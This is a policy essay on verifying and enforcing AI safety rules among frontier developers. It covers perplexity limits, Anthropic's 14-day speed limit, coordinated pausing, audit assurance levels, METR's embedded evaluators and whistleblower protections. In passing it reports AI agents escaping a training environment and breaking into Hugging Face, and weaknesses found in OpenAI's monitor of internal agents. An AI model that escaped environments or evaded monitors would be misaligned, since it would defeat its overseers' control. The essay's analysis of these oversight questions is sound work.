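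These triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. A rule can use compute as a cheap first check to determine which developers must run the expensive tests, then use the test results to determine what those developers must do next.

### The argument over perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier.

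A model predicts text by giving a probability to each token that might come next. Take a text of N tokens that the model has not seen before, and let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position i. Then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model reads a three-token text and assigns the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The average of −ln p, where p is the probability of each correct token, is 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. The model does as well as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A better model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 has an average of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers call this average the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, before reinforcement learning, in which it is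 rewarded for completing tasks well.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so developers should track progress in prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

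Pachocki therefore offers a trigger and a required action. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, read their essay as a fancy way of proposing no limits. That reading is unfair to Pachocki's version, but a limit cannot stop anyone unless it includes a number.

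The number also needs frequent checks. Pachocki published results for 13 models, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would have taken about eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, so an annual audit could miss the whole window. The acceleration is not certain, since the test data were limited, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

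Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A serious objection to limiting loss is that loss doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. A Chinese news article, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

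Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to rule on a company that had changed its training method for reasons that might be genuine.

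Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous.

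Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while the one that divides it into 130 has a loss per token of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to object as well as a scientific one. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this problem.

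Much of the proposal survives if loss is one trigger among several. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Suppose a duty began when a model's loss fell below 0.88 or its capability score passed 145. The loss figures in a Chinese commentary by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, show how this would have worked:

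| Model | Loss | Capability score | Does the duty begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes, because of its loss |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Yes, because of its score |

Because the rule joins the two measures with "or", a company that wants to avoid it has to hide the model's ability on both, and a model that does badly on tests of useful work is harder to sell. If the rule averaged the measures instead, the company could offset a high capability score by making the model's loss look worse.

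Loss can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, which gives the judge an early warning. An independent body would have to hold the test text, because a developer with the text could train on it or avoid it. The body would also need to inspect the training methods for tricks. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily, and they support even the simple version of the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges it.

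Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do while waiting at the limit. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A thief or a departing employee could take those methods to a company outside the agreement, and if the limit were lifted, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without it. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. This would make the slowdown last longer, but a limit on research is much harder to check, because an idea leaves less evidence than a training run.

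### Amodei's steps and his speed limit

Dario Amodei's proposals concern how fast companies move as well as how far. In September 2026 Amodei set out three steps:

- Frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, who confirm that the companies are keeping their commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
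- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises them.

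| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block release and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors |
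| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up |

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

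The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the old model. Suppose a new model would let them work one and a half times as fast. In a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new model, so they lose about five days. In a wait of 60 to 90 days, they lose 20 to 30. If the new model would triple their speed, they lose about nine days in the shorter wait and 40 to 60 in the longer one. The limit therefore slows companies most when AI is accelerating research most, and no one has to measure the acceleration.

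The wait also limits how often a model can help build its own successor. If each model helps improve the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 successive models a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. Training also takes time, so the shorter wait probably changes little at present, and Anthropic's version is better understood as a trial of the rule than as a real limit on the pace of development.

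A law would need to close some gaps. "Significantly more capable" needs a numerical threshold, which reopens the argument over perplexity. A company could leave a model's training unfinished and use the nearly complete version for research. The exemption for safety work is necessary but easy to abuse, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Drafters could start the clock when anyone first uses a version of the model for research, and count doubtful projects as capability work, as Westover and Sheffield suggest.

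Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January and moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety and security. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. They are evidence that a leading company can exercise some restraint, but rivals cannot plan around them because they may end at any time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that following it should not protect a company from being sued. But he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". He also argues that when a company tries to set a good example by leading the race, it makes everyone else race harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but replies that other companies also copy a leader's good practices, partly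 to compete for staff. Both effects are probably real, but Amodei offers hiring anecdotes and no measurement of which is larger, so a sceptic has little reason to take his side.

Others want less. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company, and reports that the idea was poorly received outside Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented from the September plan, according to Parekh, and officials in Washington called it a hoax. It is healthy to be suspicious when a market leader asks for rules, and there is some reason to suspect thresholds that could hold every company in its place. There is less reason to suspect the speed limit in the form Anthropic adopted. Only a company whose model advances the frontier has to wait, so the limit slows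 the leader and followers can catch up.

Such a law had little chance in Congress in 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company might accept a burdensome rule only if its competitors follow it too, and drafters can write that condition into the rule. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett did this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the others, who also pause related work. Researchers then study the danger and put precautions in place, and the developers resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

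Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or obey a law. The shared auditor deserves more attention than it gets, because it can apply one standard to every developer without passing one company's secrets to another. A separate difficulty is that competition law might not allow rivals to pause together.

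The scheme is attractive mainly because it stops penalising honesty. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. No rival had to stop. In the earlier payoff example, coordinated pausing moves a company from earning 1, when it alone is careful, to earning 10, when its rival is careful too.

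Even under a rule that can be checked, a developer that finds a danger loses time by pausing, so it may be tempted to avoid looking or to use a weak test. A company that has fallen behind might interpret a doubtful result as a failure because it wants the leader to stop. Both problems are good reasons to let an outsider choose the tests and decide whether a model has failed.

Company safety policies have used conditions for the opposite purpose, to let a developer relax its precautions when a rival is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep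 its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the earlier promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Instead, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Rivals cannot trigger that delay by behaving well, so the promise gives them no reason to do so.

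An escape clause can deter a company from breaking the rule, as the threat to end cooperation does in the payoff example, if the company knows about the clause and expects others to discover the breach soon. The clause cannot deter a company that never joined the agreement or would rather have no rule at all. In that case, it only allows the other companies to follow that company's example.

False alarms can also end a rule if one company's apparent breach releases the others. Suppose four companies each have a 5 percent chance per quarter of appearing to break the rule, and any apparent breach releases the rest. The chance that the rule survives a year is 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. If most of the alarms are false, and investigation cuts each company's quarterly chance of a confirmed breach to 0.5 percent, the rule has a 92 percent chance of surviving the year. OpenAI's requirement to confirm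 that the risks have changed is therefore valuable, but OpenAI does the confirming itself, when it has a reason to conclude that they have.

The argument that one more careless company adds little risk also depends on the kind of danger. If a rival's model will already explain to anyone how to attack a certain kind of computer, a second model that gives the same explanation may add little risk. But a second model does add to the risk of losing control, because each model can escape separately. If two unguarded models each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total risk from 2 to almost 4 percent.

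Drafters can write an escape clause in the same form as any other rule. An outside evaluator would trigger it by finding that a named rival had released a model above a stated threshold without a particular safeguard. The company could then relax only the matching safeguard, after 30 days' public notice to give the rival time to correct its mistake. The permission would lapse after 90 days unless the evaluator confirmed that the breach was continuing. The clause should never cover safeguards against loss of control, because dropping those adds a new danger, whatever the rival has done.

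## Checking whether developers comply

A rule with a clear trigger and a deadline is useful only if someone can check whether a company has kept it. Verification means getting evidence of compliance beyond the developer's own word. A developer's published reports are the cheapest evidence and the easiest to slant. Outsiders learn more by testing finished models, and still more by auditing how the company works or spending months in its offices. But deeper checks cost more and expose more trade secrets.

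### What companies publish about themselves

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His praise assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, and readers cannot test that assumption. The company chooses the questions, takes the measurements, writes the summary and pays for all of it.

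Outsiders can at least check the reasoning that developers publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In an updated review, METR noted that the report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. Readers therefore could not judge whether the unpublished evidence was any stronger.

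### Tests of finished models

An outside tester usually reaches a model through an online connection much like a customer's, gives it tasks and records what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. It estimates that an engagement of a few weeks to a few months costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The developer, a government or the tester's donors may pay.

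They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which a tester's accurate findings about one system give a false picture of the whole company. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, some only internally and with wider permissions than the public product. It can also loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test. The break-ins of 2026 happened with the filters off, so a tester who checked only the public models would probably have found nothing wrong.

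### Audits and levels of assurance

An auditor examines both how a company makes decisions and what its models do. The auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests to check the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs) to show the public how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
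|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months, with samples of logs, computing records, internal safety documents and interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
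| High (AAL-3) | Years, with access to every model and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion by several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

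In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that no one had yet gone beyond limited assurance. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought high assurance would be very difficult to achieve and very high assurance would be infeasible without new technology.

The largest gap is between moderate and high assurance, because an auditor at the moderate level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Rivals in a stag hunt could probably accept that assumption, but in a prisoner's dilemma, where developers gain by cheating, a moderate audit would mostly catch careless violations rather than deliberate ones.

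Sampling, similarly, can only catch violations in runs that the developer logs. Suppose a developer has skipped the required search for a route to the internet before 2 percent of its unfiltered test runs. An auditor who checks 20 runs at random has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and one who checks 100 has an 87 percent chance, but neither will find any if the developer keeps those runs out of the log. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power and looking for gaps. If a company had the capacity for 100 units of work and its records account for only 93, the auditor can ask about the other seven.

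A company usually pays for its own audit, as the Gujarat factories did. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. The six companies that signed the White House accord must hire auditors by December 31. Even if one auditor worked for all six and earned the same amount from each, each would provide about 17 percent of its fees unless it had other clients. An auditor could stay under the limit by taking on clients outside frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher in such a small industry, but they would require somebody other than the developer to pay for any audit at the high level.

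### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. Their job was to verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged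 its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

An evaluator working on site might hear of a breach within days, whereas an annual auditor may find it almost a year late. Hearing sooner would shorten the detection delay k in the earlier payoff example. On-site evaluators can also ask follow-up questions and notice when practice differs from the paperwork. But six people cannot watch a company of thousands, and they may never learn of meetings they aren't invited to.

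Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, has long kept teams of examiners inside the largest ones. The law lets the examiners see the banks' records, and the banks cannot send them away. Banks must pay the regulator fees, even when they dislike its findings. The examiners publish very little about individual banks, but the regulator can order a bank to change.

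Even examiners with these powers miss problems. In 2012, about 65 of them worked on site at JPMorgan Chase while traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted information about the trades from its reports to the regulator. Examiners can also grow too friendly with the people they watch, so the regulator rotates those in charge, and senior examiners must by law wait a year before joining a bank they oversaw.

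Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the comparison with banking absurd. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges considers the most serious problem. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which are worth money. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

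Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but this matters more than its staff's friendships. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that its staff can be blunt with people they know, but they cannot order the company to do anything. Gyges is also right about staff numbers. If all six signatories of the accord wanted a team of six, METR would need 36 people, and it has about 35 employees in total.

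| Question | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | A stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee but gets free tokens | All developers pay into a common fund |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR does, but Anthropic can require redactions | A public body reads the full text and settles disputes |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic | An independent body, for stated misconduct |
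| Can evaluators join the company? | METR disclosed one job offer, which its employee declined | Only after a waiting period |

The right to publish is the strongest of Anthropic's terms. According to Сизов, the company cannot veto a report. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

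The weakest term is the one on removing evaluators, and rival developers could strengthen it without a new law. Auditors in other fields draw an adverse conclusion when a client refuses access without a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. Developers could agree to treat a company that sends its evaluators away as having failed the check until it admits others.

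Deep access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works inside several developers would be a tempting target, so it needs security as good as theirs, which will be expensive for a non-profit.

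### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is an example of what deep access makes possible. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

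The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate over the previous year and a half. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

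METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

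The public cannot check the best evidence for these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of it. METR explains that the company had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could list these subjects in a table but not describe what it had seen.

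This right was much broader than the categories in the October announcement, although the assessment had begun two months before that. Anthropic has a serious reason for it, since a report that helped rivals build AI faster would defeat the purpose of checking. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything interesting about AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to demand the full report. It would be better if a regulator with good security routinely read every such report unredacted, so that the company was not the only judge of its redactions.

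The access proved useful when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

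METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public version of the report was defensibly worded but understated the acceleration in R&D, and only someone who had also read the non-public version could have known.

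A rival could learn from this that Anthropic was speeding up and that AI was probably the main reason, but not the methods, which the redactions were meant to hide. It learned very little about whether Anthropic was keeping its promises, because METR was measuring the company's strength. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, news of a competitor's strength can push others to take less care over safety.

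METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and rivals would have learned more about the company's conduct from the result. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Its rivals have good reason to ask for the check again, because Anthropic has itself proposed that developers track this division.

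Rules with yes-or-no answers would make secrecy less of a problem. For Anthropic's 14-day speed limit, an embedded evaluator could check the usage records and publish one sentence on whether the company had waited. Rivals would learn what they most need to know, and no research methods would be revealed. A second evaluator should be able to repeat the check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about repeatable tests.

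### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about breaches that no evaluator has thought to ask about, as the engineers at Peach Bottom did. But employees can lose a lot by speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

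California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general, the federal government or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team must rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking.

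Breaking a voluntary agreement is usually not against the law, so an employee who revealed that a company had ignored a promised 14-day wait might have no legal protection. Developers could solve much of this problem by writing the shared rule into the safety frameworks that California law requires them to publish and follow. Breaking the rule would then violate that law, and safety staff who reported it would be protected. The agreement itself could promise the same protection to all other workers, including contractors.

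Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is unlikely to tempt somebody whose stock in an AI company is worth millions. Protection from dismissal and a quick, competent response to reports probably matter more.

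An employee who gives a tip may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. Embedded evaluators would be good people to receive the tip, because they understand the work and can look at the records the same day. A tip could also direct a small team to the right place among thousands of projects.

### Reporting incidents

When a company reports its own accidents, it warns rivals and gives regulators a record. State and European laws already set deadlines for some reports, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. But a company hiding a breach will not report it, so incident reports reveal concealment only when several parties must file them separately. In the hacking tests of 2026, the developer, the firm that ran the test environment and sometimes the victim each held part of the evidence. If all of them had to report to the same office, that office would notice if the developer's report was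 missing.

Companies also report less when every report leads to a fine. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before anyone studies the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

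AI developers could copy the distinction. A company that promptly reported that a model had accidentally reached the internet without causing harm would face no penalty for the incident itself. Hiding it would be a separate and more serious offence. Reports of near misses are especially valuable in AI because a model that almost escapes from one company's test environment may escape from another's.

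### Sharing findings between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main body for this purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their systems, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

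The agreement helps companies that want to warn one another, but members decide what to share, so it cannot show that a company has kept a rule. It was more than a year old when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, yet Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI had told the public. This suggests that Anthropic had received no equally useful private warning.

Most warnings don't need to contain trade secrets. A developer can tell its rivals that a supplier's test environment had an open route to the internet, and how to look for it, without saying which model was being tested or how well it performed. Harder cases require people whom both sides trust. In company mergers, "clean teams" see confidential information from both businesses but stay out of decisions where that information could give either side an advantage. A clean team at the Forum could compare members' incident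 reports and share only the lessons with members.

A shared evaluator can do this for compliance as well as for warnings. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. That compares well with the November assessment, perhaps because the questions touched less on how each company builds its models.

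Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who works for several rivals may accidentally pass information between them. Using separate staff for each company would reduce this risk, with one senior person comparing their conclusions without seeing the technical records. But a company can more easily trust a finding that its rival has complied when the same auditors have just inspected the company's own files.

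### Signs that a check is failing

Rivals and the public can often spot a weak check without seeing any secret evidence.

- The remit covers one well-behaved model, or it shrinks after the work has started. Auditors need the freedom to widen an inquiry when they find something, and should say publicly when a company has narrowed it.
- Evaluators get access after the company has announced a launch date. Any serious finding then means an embarrassing delay, and everyone involved has a reason to play it down. The period before launch should begin only when the evaluators confirm that they have what they need.
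- The auditor depends on one client for its income or its access. Refusing fees does not remove this problem entirely, because METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future.
- The company says it has fixed a fault and nobody goes back to look. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but as Bot Mutiny reported, METR had not verified this.
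- The conclusion has no expiry date. A finding about one version of a model should name the version and its safety settings, and lapse when the developer makes a significant change to either.

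## Making breaches costly

An evaluator's proof that a developer broke a rule may change nothing if the developer loses nothing by breaking it. Since 2023, AI companies have made several public safety promises with no penalty for breaking them, and researchers have studied how well the companies kept them.

### The record of earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the next year. The commitments included testing models for dangers, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but nobody was responsible for checking that the companies complied.

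In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. Companies did best on promises that took little effort to keep or helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only Anthropic reported a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and 11 companies scored zero on securing their model weights. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. The Forum's technical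 guidance may have helped, but its members include some of the largest AI companies, which have more staff to do the work and write it up.

The scores depend on what companies publish, so they can miss both good and bad conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it, perhaps for good reason, scores zero. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no such models. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, so the 53 percent figure should not be read as the share of promises they kept.

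At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies by February 2025 on how they would handle severe risks, including when a risk would be too great to accept. Four more joined later. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that the signatories had fallen short, but missing the deadline carried no penalty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies.

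Some companies that did publish policies later weakened them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain dangers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic came first with a C+, the same grade it had received in the previous edition, before it dropped its promise to stop training. A bad grade is therefore a weak penalty for a leading company, which can drop a safety commitment and still come first.

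The index also relies largely on public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and that several of the experts were already very worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises models that customers can download and fit with their own controls. The most awkward limitation is timing, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, only weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

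Testing how models behave avoids some of these problems. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models act as agents, with downloadable models doing worst. But such a tracker can't show whether a company skipped a safety check if the finished product behaves well.

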